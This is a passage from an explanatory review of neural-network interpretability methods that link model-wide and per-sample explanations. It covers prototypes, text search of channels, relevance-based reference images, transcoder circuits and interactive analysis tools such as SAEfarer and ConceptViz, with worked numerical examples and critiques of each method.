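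Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the contributions work better than plain activations, using 20 ImageNet classes and three networks, including VGG-16. In one test, the method assigned held-out images to one of eight similar animal classes, each with one prototype. It was right 56% to 71% of the time with contributions and 25% to 42% with activations, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Part of this gap may arise because a contribution to a class's logit already depends on the weights for that class.

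Another test measures more directly what the network relies on. The researchers took the features that ranked highest in the nearest prototype, switched them off one after another, and measured the fall in the logit. The overall score for VGG-16 was 12.2 with contributions and 11.9 with each channel's highest activation. Contributions also scored higher on the other two networks, by somewhat larger margins. So contributions identify features that matter more to the output, but the advantage in this test is modest.

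The analyst still has to choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes describe the class in finer detail, but they are less stable when the training images change, and they did not clearly improve results in the switching-off test. The covariance matrices also need a lot of data. A full matrix for the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 131,328 separate entries, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images.

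Clustering returns groups even when the data has none, so a useful check is whether the same groups recur when the data changes. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the fuel economy of cars. It fits a simple model around each of 157 cars and clusters the resulting coefficients into three groups, then repeats the procedure with slightly altered fuel figures and looks for groups that persist. Dreyer and colleagues ran a comparable check by computing five prototypes on different subsets of the images and matching them across subsets. The matched prototypes had an average similarity between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the network.

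Another problem is that several prototypes may show nearly the same pattern. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) choose prototypes partly for how much their feature scores differ. On six benchmark datasets, a simple stand-in model built from these prototypes reproduced the original model's predictions as well as when prototypes were chosen without this criterion, and sometimes better.

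The choice of what to cluster also affects which shortcuts are found. *Ensuring medical AI safety* compares two options on melanoma images, using a network that detects skin cancer. Clustering the pixel heatmaps revealed shortcuts with a fixed position, such as the black circle that some microscopes leave around the lesion. Clustering the contributions of internal channels revealed more complex groups that depended less on position. This makes sense because the same channel can respond to a sticking plaster anywhere in the image.

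### Searching a network by text

PCX can show that a channel matters for a class, but a person still has to look at reference images to find out what the channel detects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates much of this work. SemanticLens represents every channel as a point in the vector space of another model, such as CLIP.

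For each channel, SemanticLens finds the 30 images that activate it most. It uses concept relevance propagation to crop each image to the part that the channel responded to. CLIP converts the crops into vectors *F(x)*, and their average is the channel's position:

*e_k = (1/30) Σ_x F(x)*

An analyst can now search for a text such as "watermark". CLIP converts the text into a vector *t*, and SemanticLens ranks the channels by

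*sim(t, e_k) − sim(t₀, e_k)*

Here *sim* is cosine similarity and *t₀* is the vector for an empty text. The subtraction removes the similarity a channel has to any text, regardless of its content.

In a ResNet50 classifier, searching for "watermark" returned channels for watermarks and other text overlaid on images. Searching for "person" returned channels that the researchers named "hijab" and "dark skin". With relevance scores, they could also check which classes used a channel. The "dark skin" channel was relevant for the class "steel drum", a possible fairness problem that the search alone would not have revealed.

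The researchers also use the search to look for concepts the network hasn't learned. They found no channel that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and interpret this as missing knowledge that more training data might supply. This conclusion is less certain than a positive match, because the network might represent a breed by a combination of channels, which a search of single channels would miss. The search also relies on each channel's top images, which may not be typical of what activates the channel.

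Automatic labels are another source of error. In a test of label faithfulness across three datasets and five networks, the best version of SemanticLens averaged 0.54, compared with 0.59 for CLIP-Dissect. The advantage of SemanticLens is instead that users can search, compare and audit all channels in the same space.

### Valid, spurious and unexpected features

An audit begins with two lists of concepts for a class. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. The spurious list included palm trees, carts, watermarks and "Indian person", because many of the training photographs show farmers at work. For each channel, SemanticLens computes the best match with either list:

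*valid_k = max over valid texts t of [sim(t, e_k) − sim(t₀, e_k)]*

The spurious score uses the same formula with the other list. A channel that matches neither list is unexpected, and a person should inspect it. Some channels match both.

These scores only describe what a channel detects, so the audit also measures how much the model uses the channel for a class. It takes the channel's highest relevance for that class on any test image and ignores channels below a threshold, which was 2.8% for "ox". The remaining channels included detectors for horns and short, rough fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people.

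The researchers then tested whether the spurious features could affect the network's answer. They used an image generator to make pictures with these features but no ox, and compared their ox logits with those of real ox photographs. They measured the difference by the AUC, the probability that a random ox photograph gets a higher logit than a random generated picture. With only one spurious feature, the AUC was above 0.98, so the network could easily tell them apart. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the generated pictures.

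A comparison with VGG-16 strengthens this evidence. The audit had found palm-tree features in the ResNet but not in VGG-16. When the researchers replaced savanna with palm trees in pictures of a man pulling a cart, the ResNet's ox score changed much more than VGG-16's. The audit therefore identified a real difference, at least in this case.

The audit covered 26 more ImageNet classes, and in every one the ResNet used at least one feature outside the valid list, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". This result does not show how often the model uses these features, because relevance here is the maximum over the test images, so a single photograph can make a feature count as relevant. In the toy example, the maximum would rank lettering first even though it matters in only 10% of the images. The maximum is a reasonable choice for finding possible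 shortcuts, but frequencies or means would be needed to judge how much the model depends on them.

The result also depends on what the analysts put on their lists. "Grassland" counted as spurious for an ox, but the valid list for "red fox" included "camouflaged in grass" and "running through snow". The same kind of background feature could pass one audit and fail another, because experts may disagree about which features the model ought to use.

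### Auditing a melanoma detector

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They took most of the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a guide for doctors whose letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The spurious concepts included hair, rulers, plasters, pen marks and reddened skin. For the embedding, they used a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin lesions.

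The network had learned some medically sensible features, such as a blue-white veil for melanoma and a regular border for harmless lesions. But red skin and blue plasters were also highly relevant for the "other" class, and rulers were slightly more relevant for melanoma than for "other".

The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off the 40 of 512 channels in the penultimate layer whose labels matched the artefacts. In the second, they removed training images that contained the artefacts, pasted artefacts onto random training images so that they would no longer predict the answer, and retrained the network. Both improved accuracy on images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

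The researchers then added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test images. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to them. With the 40 channels switched off, a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, so the network must have been responding to the tint through other channels, which the audit had missed or labelled as something else.

The direction of this drop is also puzzling, because if red skin counts as evidence for "other", a red tint should make that answer more likely on non-melanoma images, not less. This may be because the tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it. Lesion colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma, so the test may have changed valid features along with the spurious one. Tinting only the surrounding skin would separate the two effects.

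## How do the model-wide and per-sample views fit together?

A per-sample explanation might attribute 3 points of a logit to a "lettering" feature. That number is computed from the photograph being explained, but the name "lettering" comes from other photographs that activate the same feature. Every explanation by learned features therefore mixes the two views, and it can mislead if the feature does something different in this photograph than in the others.

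Some methods guard against this by choosing reference images according to how the network used the feature. Others compute links between features, so one link can be used for many samples.

### Reference images that show a use

Analysts usually illustrate a channel with the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which instead picks the images on which the channel contributed most to an output. Each image gets the score

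*T(x) = Σ_p R_k,p(x, c)*

where *R_k,p(x, c)* is the relevance of channel *k* at position *p* for the logit of class *c*. As with activations, the analyst can use the largest value instead of the sum.

For example, suppose a channel responds to thin white lines, and three photographs produce these made-up values:

| Photograph | Activation | Effect on the logit per unit | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
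| Vase with a cracked glaze | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Window blinds | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Safe with a name stamped on the picture | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

Sorting by activation puts the vase at the top, and an analyst would probably call the channel "fine white lines". Sorting by relevance puts the safe at the top, which suggests "white lettering". Both names are correct, but the first describes what the channel responds to and the second describes what the network uses it for.

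The class *c* can be any class, including a wrong answer. One channel can therefore have a different set of reference images for every class that uses it.

Ranking reference images by relevance has two drawbacks. The most relevant images for "safe" will mostly show safes, so they share dials and doors as well as whatever the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues reduce this problem by masking each image with the channel's own heatmap, computed by concept relevance propagation. Any faults in the propagation rules also affect which images are chosen, whereas ranking by activation doesn't use those rules.

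### One watermark, many classes

In a real case similar to the stamped safe, Achtibat and colleagues gave a version of VGG-16 a photograph of a safe, and the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. For one of the later convolutional layers, they added up each channel's relevance within that band. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 had the highest totals. These channels seem to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activate them most. The images chosen by relevance suggest that the network mainly uses them for white strokes in written characters.

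To test how much the answer depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant in that region, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes at each step. The watermark channels helped the network recognise the safe, but they were not decisive. The researchers conclude that the network can use other features to recognise safes that have no watermark. This is plausible, but it is a broad conclusion to draw from one photograph, since the network might have little except the lettering to use if a safe were partly hidden. They also mention another example in which the network depended strongly on such an artefact.

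The researchers then went from the single sample back to the whole dataset, searching for the classes in which channel 361 had the highest relevance. Besides "safe", they found "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", all with similar watermarks in some of their photographs. The marks are faint and easy to overlook, which may be why nobody had removed them from the dataset. Heatmaps for channel 361 alone confirmed that its relevance in these photographs came from the characters in the watermarks.

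The search also found legitimate uses of channel 361. It responds to the whiskers in photographs of pumas and to the web in photographs of spider webs. Because the channel is spurious for some classes and useful for others, it cannot be correctly labeled good or bad for the whole model.

Repairs have to take this into account. Switching the channel off everywhere might make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction for each affected class. In the toy classifier for safes, this would mean changing the weight of lettering for "safe" from 3 to 0 and keeping lettering's weights for other classes. A channel in the middle of VGG-16 has no single weight for each class, so the correction would have to block the channel's influence on only the affected classes.

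### Similar activations, opposite effects

Achtibat and colleagues also looked for channels that duplicate one another. For each pair of channels in a layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two channels' activation maps on each reference image of either channel. They averaged these values to get a similarity between 0 and 1, which they used to group the channels.

One group in the last convolutional layer formed around channel 446. Its reference images show keyboard keys, telephone buttons, round dials and roofing shingles photographed at an angle. An analyst who wanted a shorter list of features might merge the group into "buttons and small tiles".

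As described earlier, though, the channels for round buttons (7 and 94) and the one for keyboard layouts (357) have nearly opposite effects on "remote control" and "laptop". Made-up contributions show what merging them would hide:

| Channel | To "remote control" | To "laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | −2 |
| 94 | 2 | −1 |
| 357 | −2 | 4 |
| 446 | 0 | 0 |
| All four merged | 3 | 1 |

The merged feature supports both classes, so an explanation based on it would omit the evidence against each. Grouping channels by their contributions to several classes would keep channels 7 and 357 separate. The published comparison covers only one group of channels and one example photograph for each of the two classes, so it doesn't show how often channels with similar activations have opposite effects.

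### An activation times a fixed link

Reference images connect samples only through a person who looks at them. Transcoders make it possible to calculate a connection. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, but a transcoder imitates what one of a transformer's MLPs does to them. It takes the MLP's input *h* and tries to produce the MLP's output:

*a = σ(W_enc h + b)*

*MLP(h) ≈ W_dec a + b′*

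Here *a* and *σ* have the same meaning as in a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector *d*, which determines what it adds to the output.

In a transformer, a layer adds its output to the token instead of replacing the token. If feature *j* in an early layer has activation *a_j*, it adds *a_j d_j*, and later layers can read this directly. Feature *i* in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the token's numbers, using its encoder vector *e_i*. The part of that sum that comes from feature *j* is

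*effect of j on i = a_j(x) × (d_j · e_i)*

The link *d_j · e_i* depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every sample, while the activation *a_j(x)* varies with the sample.

Suppose tokens have two numbers and a later feature for "anger" has the encoder vector (1, 1). Three earlier features have the decoder vectors (1, 2) for fire, (2, −1) for round outlines and (−2, 1) for snow. The links are then 3, 1 and −1. Two icons might give:

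| Earlier feature | Link to "anger" | Activation in icon A | Effect in A | Activation in icon B | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Round outline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Snow | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Total | | | 7 | | 1 |

The links belong to the model-wide view and the effects to the per-sample view. Multiplying a feature's link by its activation in a sample gives its effect there, and multiplying the link by the mean activation gives the mean effect. For example, fire has a link of 3 and a mean activation of 1 over the two icons, so its mean effect is 1 × 3 = 3, the mean of its effects in the two icons, 6 and 0. This average doesn't show that fire matters in only one of them.

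The effects explain the input to the "anger" feature, which may differ from its activation. If the transcoder keeps only its strongest features, "anger" might be inactive on icon B despite its positive input of 1.

### Where the fixed link stops working

This formula describes only the direct route from one feature to another, within a single token. Information can also reach the later feature through self-attention, which copies it from other tokens. For feature *j* at token *s* and feature *i* at token *t*, one attention head contributes

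*a_j(x) × α_st(x) × (d_j · M e_i)*

Here *M* is a fixed matrix that describes what the head copies, and *α_st(x)* is the attention weight, which varies by sample and determines how much token *t* takes in from token *s*. If the fixed part is 4 and the activation is 2 in two samples, an attention weight of 0.5 gives an effect of 4, while a weight of 0.05 gives 0.4. The effect differs tenfold even though the feature is equally active.

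Normalisation causes a similar problem, because it makes a feature's addition count for less in a token that already contains large numbers.

A common remedy is to calculate a separate link for each sample:

*effect of j on i = a_j(x) × (d_j · J(x) e_i)*

The Jacobian *J(x)* is a table of how strongly each number in the earlier token affects each number in the later one. To compute it, the analyst freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the other nonlinear steps at their values for this sample. Everything that remains is linear, so the effects, together with those of the constants, add up exactly to the later feature's input. But the link applies only to this sample. Because the attention weights are frozen, the explanation also leaves out why the network attended to those tokens, which may be the most interesting part of the decision.

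Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how well fixed links can describe features in three language models. They used the weights to find words with unusually strong links to a feature, either directly or through earlier features. Then they ran each word through the model by itself and kept only the words that activated the feature. This produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share dropped in the middle layers, where many features respond only in particular contexts.

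One feature in layer 20 of Gemma activates on forms of the word "all", but its strongest direct links to words were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its links to earlier features were more useful. Two earlier features with strong fixed links to it also appeared in a separate calculation for the prompt "The team completed all". One of them contributed 8.03 there, almost as much as the 8.91 from the word "all" itself.

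The check on single words can also reject a meaningful link. Another Gemma feature responds to code that draws plots, and it has a strong link from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate the plotting feature on their own, so the method discarded them. It kept "receptor", which does activate the feature but gives a poor idea of its main use.

An intermediate approach adjusts each fixed link according to how often the two features are active together in a dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the adjusted links can differ greatly from the originals and change with the dataset. This brings back the dependence on samples that fixed links were supposed to avoid.

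### Circuits for single images

A circuit is a graph of how features affect one another and the output. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used transcoders to find out how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a red face and flames. They trained one transcoder with 49,152 features for each of the model's 12 layers. Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The transcoders therefore imitated the MLPs well, but each could use 1,024 features per token, far more than the sparse autoencoders described earlier.

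To build a circuit, the researchers start with the logit for the correct word, give it a credit of 1, and trace the effects backwards. Each feature passes its credit to the earlier features that raised its activation, in proportion to their effects. For example, a feature with a credit of 0.6 and incoming effects of 6 and 3 passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The researchers ignore negative effects, so the circuit can't show what counted against an answer.

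Ding and colleagues built a separate circuit for every image, even though their derivation uses fixed links. Across 3,000 icons, the circuits had 162 features on average, ranging from 16 to 643. To return to a model-wide view, they compared and grouped the paths through these circuits. Colours and simple shapes received the largest share of credit in every layer, while the share for objects grew in deeper layers. For icons that contained the written word, the path was often different, running from strokes to text features.

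The circuits seem to matter for the model's predictions. Adding noise to features that carried half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct word about sevenfold, while similar noise on random features had almost no effect. But nearly restoring the logit required a circuit plus 3% to 4% of the features outside it, chosen for their high activation.

The feature labels also combine the two views. For each feature and concept, the researchers calculate how well the feature's activations match the presence of the concept across many reference images. For a particular image, they keep this score if an AI model marked the concept as present, and set it to zero otherwise. A feature for both red things and circles therefore gets the label "red" on an image with red things but no circles.

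This is a sensible way to handle polysemantic features, but it may make the circuits look more reasonable than they are, because it only allows labels for things that are in the image. If the network mistook orange hair for fire, the feature could not be labeled "fire", and the mistake would not be visible in the circuit.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, which takes images and text as input. They used the Jacobian for each prompt and included the transcoders' reconstruction errors as separate nodes in the graph. In one experiment, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and switched on features for Earth that they had found with a different picture. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth. This is evidence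 that a feature found on one sample can keep its role on another, which a circuit for a single prompt can't establish.

Another circuit helped to explain why the model answered "5" when asked how many fingers were on a hand with six. The graph contained a direct route from the image to a feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five, and then to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six objects in this graph, although they had found features for groups of three in other tasks. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting.

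These results require considerable computation and manual work. One graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on a high-end processor, and collecting examples to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 hours of processor time. People then grouped the features and named the groups. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes quantitative evaluation difficult, so their circuits are better evidence about particular prompts than about the model in general.

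### Learning the link between parts and wholes

Benou and Riklin Raviv keep the link fixed by learning it from data. Their local-global method trains two sparse autoencoders on the same vision model. One has 8,192 features for patches, such as "car" or "crosswalk", and the other has 2,048 features for whole images, such as "street". A table of weights called the bridge matrix, *C*, predicts the image features from the patch features:

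*z ≈ ReLU(C ā + b)*

Here *z* lists the activations of the image features, and *ā* lists each patch feature's average activation over the image. The entries of *C* can't be negative, and about 99.5% of them are zero, so each image feature has fairly few parts.

For a particular image, the score of patch feature *j* as a part of image feature *i* is

*s_ij(x) = C_ij × ā_j(x)*

Suppose "street" has a link of 0.8 to "car" and 1.5 to "crosswalk". If the average activation is 2 for "car" and 0.4 for "crosswalk", then "car" scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and "crosswalk" scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Each score is again a sample's activation times a fixed link.

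The researchers first train the two autoencoders separately. They then freeze both and fit the bridge so that it predicts the image features and retains enough information to rebuild the original image vector. Finally, they alternate between adjusting the patch autoencoder and the bridge to fit each other.

They tested the bridge on the outlined photographs from their naming test, which cover 40 parts of 11 kinds of object. For each part and each kind of object, they found the best-matching feature, then checked whether the bridge linked birds to wings, cars to wheels and so on. They compared the bridge with two statistics calculated from the same features. Co-occurrence is the share of a patch feature's total activation that falls on images where the image feature is active. Mutual information measures how much more often the two are active together than chance would predict.

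| Method | Precision (CLIP) | Recall (CLIP) | F1 (CLIP) | F1 (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge matrix | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.741 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.526 |
| Mutual information | 0.923 | 0.300 | 0.453 | 0.437 |

Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, recall is the share of correct links that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. On CLIP, co-occurrence found 25 of the 40 correct links and proposed 5 wrong ones. The bridge found about 36 and proposed about 4 wrong ones. Much of this improvement comes from the third training stage, without which recall was only 0.675. Using each patch feature's maximum instead of averaging over patches reduced F1 to 0.36.

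The size of the advantage is a little uncertain. The researchers chose the cutoffs for the two statistics to give the whole table as many zeros as the bridge, and these cutoffs may not be the best for the 40 parts in the test. A looser cutoff might have found more of the missing links but would probably have added wrong ones too.

The more serious limitation is that the bridge is a statistical fit between two sets of activations, not part of the vision model. A transcoder's links come from vectors that stand in for the model's own MLPs. A link in the bridge from "wing" to "bird" shows that wing features help predict the bird feature, but not that CLIP computed one from the other. The bridge also can't represent negative evidence, such as round buttons counting against "laptop".

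The same concern applies to the researchers' interventions. Suppressing the feature for a snake's body, only within the snake's outline, lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7% on average. Suppressing random features had virtually no effect. But the change reached the classifier through the bridge, not through CLIP's own layers, so the experiment shows that the explanation matches the new classifier Benou and Riklin Raviv built on these features. It provides less evidence about CLIP itself.

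### Interlayer concept graphs

Kim and colleagues, who also developed the receptive-field method described earlier, built an interlayer concept graph. Its nodes are the same for the whole model, but its links are specific to each image. To find the nodes, they clustered 50,000 activation vectors in each layer of a ResNet50 and treated each cluster centre as a concept. Because the vectors came from images of many classes, a bird's torso can be the same node for several species.

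For one image and two layers, the method computes the links as follows:

1. Rewrite the activations in the earlier layer as a combination of a few concepts.
2. Run this approximation through the network's own layers up to the later layer.
3. Measure how closely the result points in the direction of a later concept, giving more weight to positions where that concept is strong.
4. Use integrated gradients to divide this score among the earlier concepts.

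Because step 2 uses the real layers, the method needs neither a transcoder nor a learned bridge. Unlike concept relevance propagation, it can explain a later concept without starting from a class logit. But the activations that enter those layers are approximate. Across the eight layers measured, the error was 37% to 69% of the original vector's length. The score also depends only on direction, so an earlier concept that makes a later one stronger without changing its direction gets no credit.

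To choose an attribution method for step 4, Kim and colleagues removed earlier concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the match with the later concept fell. They also added the concepts one at a time. Over 100 images, integrated gradients gave the steepest changes in both tests. The match was sometimes better with only some of the concepts present than with all of them, because the rest counted against the later concept.

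For photographs of house finches, the graph shows a "red" concept in an early layer contributing to a later "bird chest" concept. The photographs are mostly grey background and contain little red, but the final answer depends heavily on the "red" concept. Similar birds share other concepts, such as "round head", so these do less to distinguish the species.

The graph can also trace a mistake. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. One route in the graph led from the lower half of the picture through concepts for striped legs and faces to "tiger cat". Another led from the upper half to concepts for boxers, and it had more influence on the result. An average over tiger cat images would probably not show the boxer route, and a heatmap would show only that both halves of the picture mattered. Kim and colleagues assess this case qualitatively, so it suggests where the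 mistake arose but doesn't establish that blocking the boxer route would have corrected it.

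## What do interactive tools put on the screen?

A network with thousands of features, run on a million images, produces far more scores than anyone can read in a list. Interactive tools let an analyst start with an overview, choose a class or a feature, and then look at single examples. They usually have several linked views, so selecting something in one view highlights it in the others. Most of these tools show activations rather than contributions.

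### From a table to a graph

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes an early tool designed with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. The user first sees a diagram of the network. Clicking on a layer opens a table with one column per neuron, in which darker circles mean stronger activations. Each row is a single input or a user-defined subset, such as all inputs of one class or all sentences that contain a certain phrase. For a subset, each circle shows the neuron's average activation. A map next to the table shows one dot per input, and hovering over a subset's row highlights its dots.

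In the paper's main example, a fictional user studies a network that sorts questions into six types. The network often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description, especially when they begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the "What is" questions into a subset, sees no clear pattern in its row, and suspects that the network hasn't learned to tell these questions apart.

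But this row is an average, so it could hide a clear pattern. A neuron with activation 10 on description questions and 0 on number questions would show 5 for an even mix of the two. Separate rows for these two types of "What is" question would be more informative.

Summit, the 2019 system that builds a graph of channels for each class, has three linked views:

- **Class map.** Each dot is an ImageNet class, and classes that strongly activate the same channels should be close together. The user can switch layers and watch the dots move. "Horsecart" starts near harvesters and snowploughs, moves towards bison and oxen in the middle layers, and ends up near machines again.
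- **Class list.** This ranks the other classes by their similarity to the selected one. It also shows each class's accuracy and a small chart of the probabilities the network gave its images.
- **Feature graph.** Each channel appears as a feature visualisation, and hovering over it brings up ten image patches that activate it strongly.

Hohman and colleagues used these graphs to compare black bears with brown bears. The two classes shared general bear features but had separate channels for fur and face colour in later layers. Summit has no view for a single photograph, so it can't show whether fur colour mattered for a particular bear.

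### Why heatmaps are not enough

In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) argue that heatmaps cannot give insight into a class because each one explains a single image. A user who wants to know how much ears or fur matter for "cat" would have to compare many heatmaps by eye. Averaging them wouldn't help much, since the ears are in a different place in each photograph. They also warn that summaries alone can mislead, so their tool covers the whole model, classes and single images.

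ConceptExplainer cuts up each class's images, groups similar pieces into concepts, and scores the concepts with TCAV. This produced 1,211 concepts for 143 ImageNet classes. One panel shows all the concepts as a grid of hexagons, another shows maps and accuracies of classes, and a third links the two. The user can also see how each concept influenced the prediction for a single image.

In one example, a user finds tigers labelled "tiger cat", the same mistake that PCX's prototypes exposed. The user clicks on a cell in a confusion matrix, which counts images by their label and predicted class, to see the 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the network classified as tigers.

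Ten people without deep learning expertise tried the tool in sessions that averaged 86 minutes, and the researchers also interviewed three experts. Three of the ten were puzzled when scores seemed to contradict the predictions, such as when the network misclassified images despite strongly positive concept scores. This can easily happen because TCAV scores don't show how large the class's logit already is or how well other classes scored. The experts wanted to see the network's internal structure alongside the concepts.

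### ChannelExplorer: from dataset to single image

*ChannelExplorer*, a tool first released in 2025 by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, is for networks whose layers output image-like grids, including convolutional classifiers and image generators. The user first chooses a few classes. The tool then groups each class's images by their activations and picks one image from each group, so that the selection covers the different kinds of image in the class.

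The user then opens a layer. For each image, the tool reduces every channel to a single number, by default the sum of its activations above an automatically chosen threshold. The views show these numbers in different ways:

| View | What it shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | One dot per image, placed by similarity of activations | Does this layer separate the classes? |
| Similarity matrix | One cell per pair of images, darker if they share more strong channels | Which classes look alike to this layer? |
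| Class hierarchy | A tree that joins similar classes and splits varied ones | Which classes belong together, and which contain subgroups? |
| Channel grid | One row per channel and one column per image | Which channels respond mainly to one class? |
| Overlay | One channel's activations on top of the image | Where in the image does the channel respond? |

The similarity matrix compares images by their strongest channels, for example the top 10% for each image. The similarity of two images is the number of channels selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one of them. If each image has 100 selected channels and they share 60, the similarity is 60 / 140 = 0.43.

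For the class "ox", the scatterplot showed two clusters, and clicking on the dots revealed muskoxen in one and bulls in the other. For "tiger cat", the later layers separated a small group of images from the rest, and these again were tigers. Activations are enough to find such labelling mistakes, because this requires knowing only which images the network represents similarly, not which features determine its answer.

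They are less suitable for the tool's other purpose, identifying the channels that contribute to the task. The channel grid ranks channels by how much their activations differ between the chosen classes. As with Summit, a channel can rank highly even if the classifier ignores it. The tool also takes absolute values before the network replaces negative totals with zero, so a channel at −8 looks as strong as one at 8, even though the channel at −8 may pass nothing on to the next layer. The researchers saw no difference in the patterns when they used values from after this step instead, and users can change the setting.

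When Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed up to 74% of the channels in one late layer of InceptionV3, the model's mean average precision fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. This shows that the layer has many spare channels, but it's weaker evidence that the ranking finds the right ones, since removing randomly chosen channels from such a redundant layer might also have little effect.

Nine graduate students used the tool for an hour each, with 25 images from five classes. All of them chose channels from the bottom half of the grid when asked for ones that don't help with classification, and removing these channels left the model's performance unchanged. Their agreement shows that people can read the grid consistently. It is weaker evidence that the order is correct, because the grid had already sorted the channels.

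### SAEfarer: starting from errors

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) introduce SAEfarer, a tool for text classifiers. Their main example is a network that sorts news articles into "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech". They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of this network. It has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

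SAEfarer has three tabs. The overview shows the classifier's confusion matrix and a chart of how often the features activate. The feature table has one row per feature, with its error rate, how often it activates, and the example that activates it most. Clicking a row opens the feature detail tab, which shows text snippets with the active words underlined, a confusion matrix for the articles that activate the feature, and a chart of how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's activation. The user can also type a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

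To rank the features, the user chooses a true class and a predicted class. Each feature's score is

*articles with the chosen true and predicted class / all articles that activate the feature*

Suppose a feature is active on 200 articles, and 30 of them are "Sci/Tech" articles that the network labelled "Business". Its score for that mistake is 30 / 200 = 15%. The user can also select "any" or "different" instead of a class, for example to rank features by overall error rate.

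A high score can come from very few articles. A feature active on four articles, two of them misclassified, has an error rate of 50% and would rank above one with 80 errors in 200 articles. The table also shows how often each feature activates, so a careful user can notice such cases.

Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking shows correlation, not cause. A feature for technology companies' profits might be active on many misclassified articles simply because those articles are about both business and technology. The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike. One feature's strongest activations are all on articles about nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones are on articles about international conflict more broadly. The feature's error rate therefore covers a wider set of articles than the top examples suggest.

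Five PhD students who knew about sparse autoencoders tried SAEfarer in two-hour sessions, including 30 minutes of free exploration. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some found features with high error rates where the errors seemed reasonable, but the text snippets were too short to show whether the network or the label was wrong. Most also wanted to see all the features active on one text. SAEfarer shows one feature at a time, so it can't explain why the network classified a particular article as it did.

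### ConceptViz: from a concept to an intervention

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, start from a concept that the user types in, much like SemanticLens's text search, but for language models. They use Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each layer. One of two domain experts who tried the tool explored "plant" as follows:

1. **Query.** The user enters "plant", and a language model suggests a more specific wording that mentions cultivation and agriculture.
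2. **Choice of layer.** The tool compares the query with automatically written descriptions of the features and ranks the layers by their best matches. The user picks layer 4.
3. **Feature map.** The matching features are highlighted on a map of the whole layer. The user opens feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".
4. **Feature details.** A chart compares how strongly texts activate the feature with how well they fit its description. One text activates it strongly but fits badly, because "plant" means a factory there. The feature evidently responds to the word as well as the idea.
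5. **Input test.** The user types new sentences and sees which words activate the feature.
6. **Output test.** The user strengthens or weakens the feature and compares the texts that the model writes.

For the last step, the tool changes the layer's activation vector *h* to

*h′ = h + s d*

where *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is a strength that the user sets. For a prompt about walking into a beautiful garden, a positive *s* produced more plants and botanical words, and a negative *s* moved the text towards surroundings and feelings.

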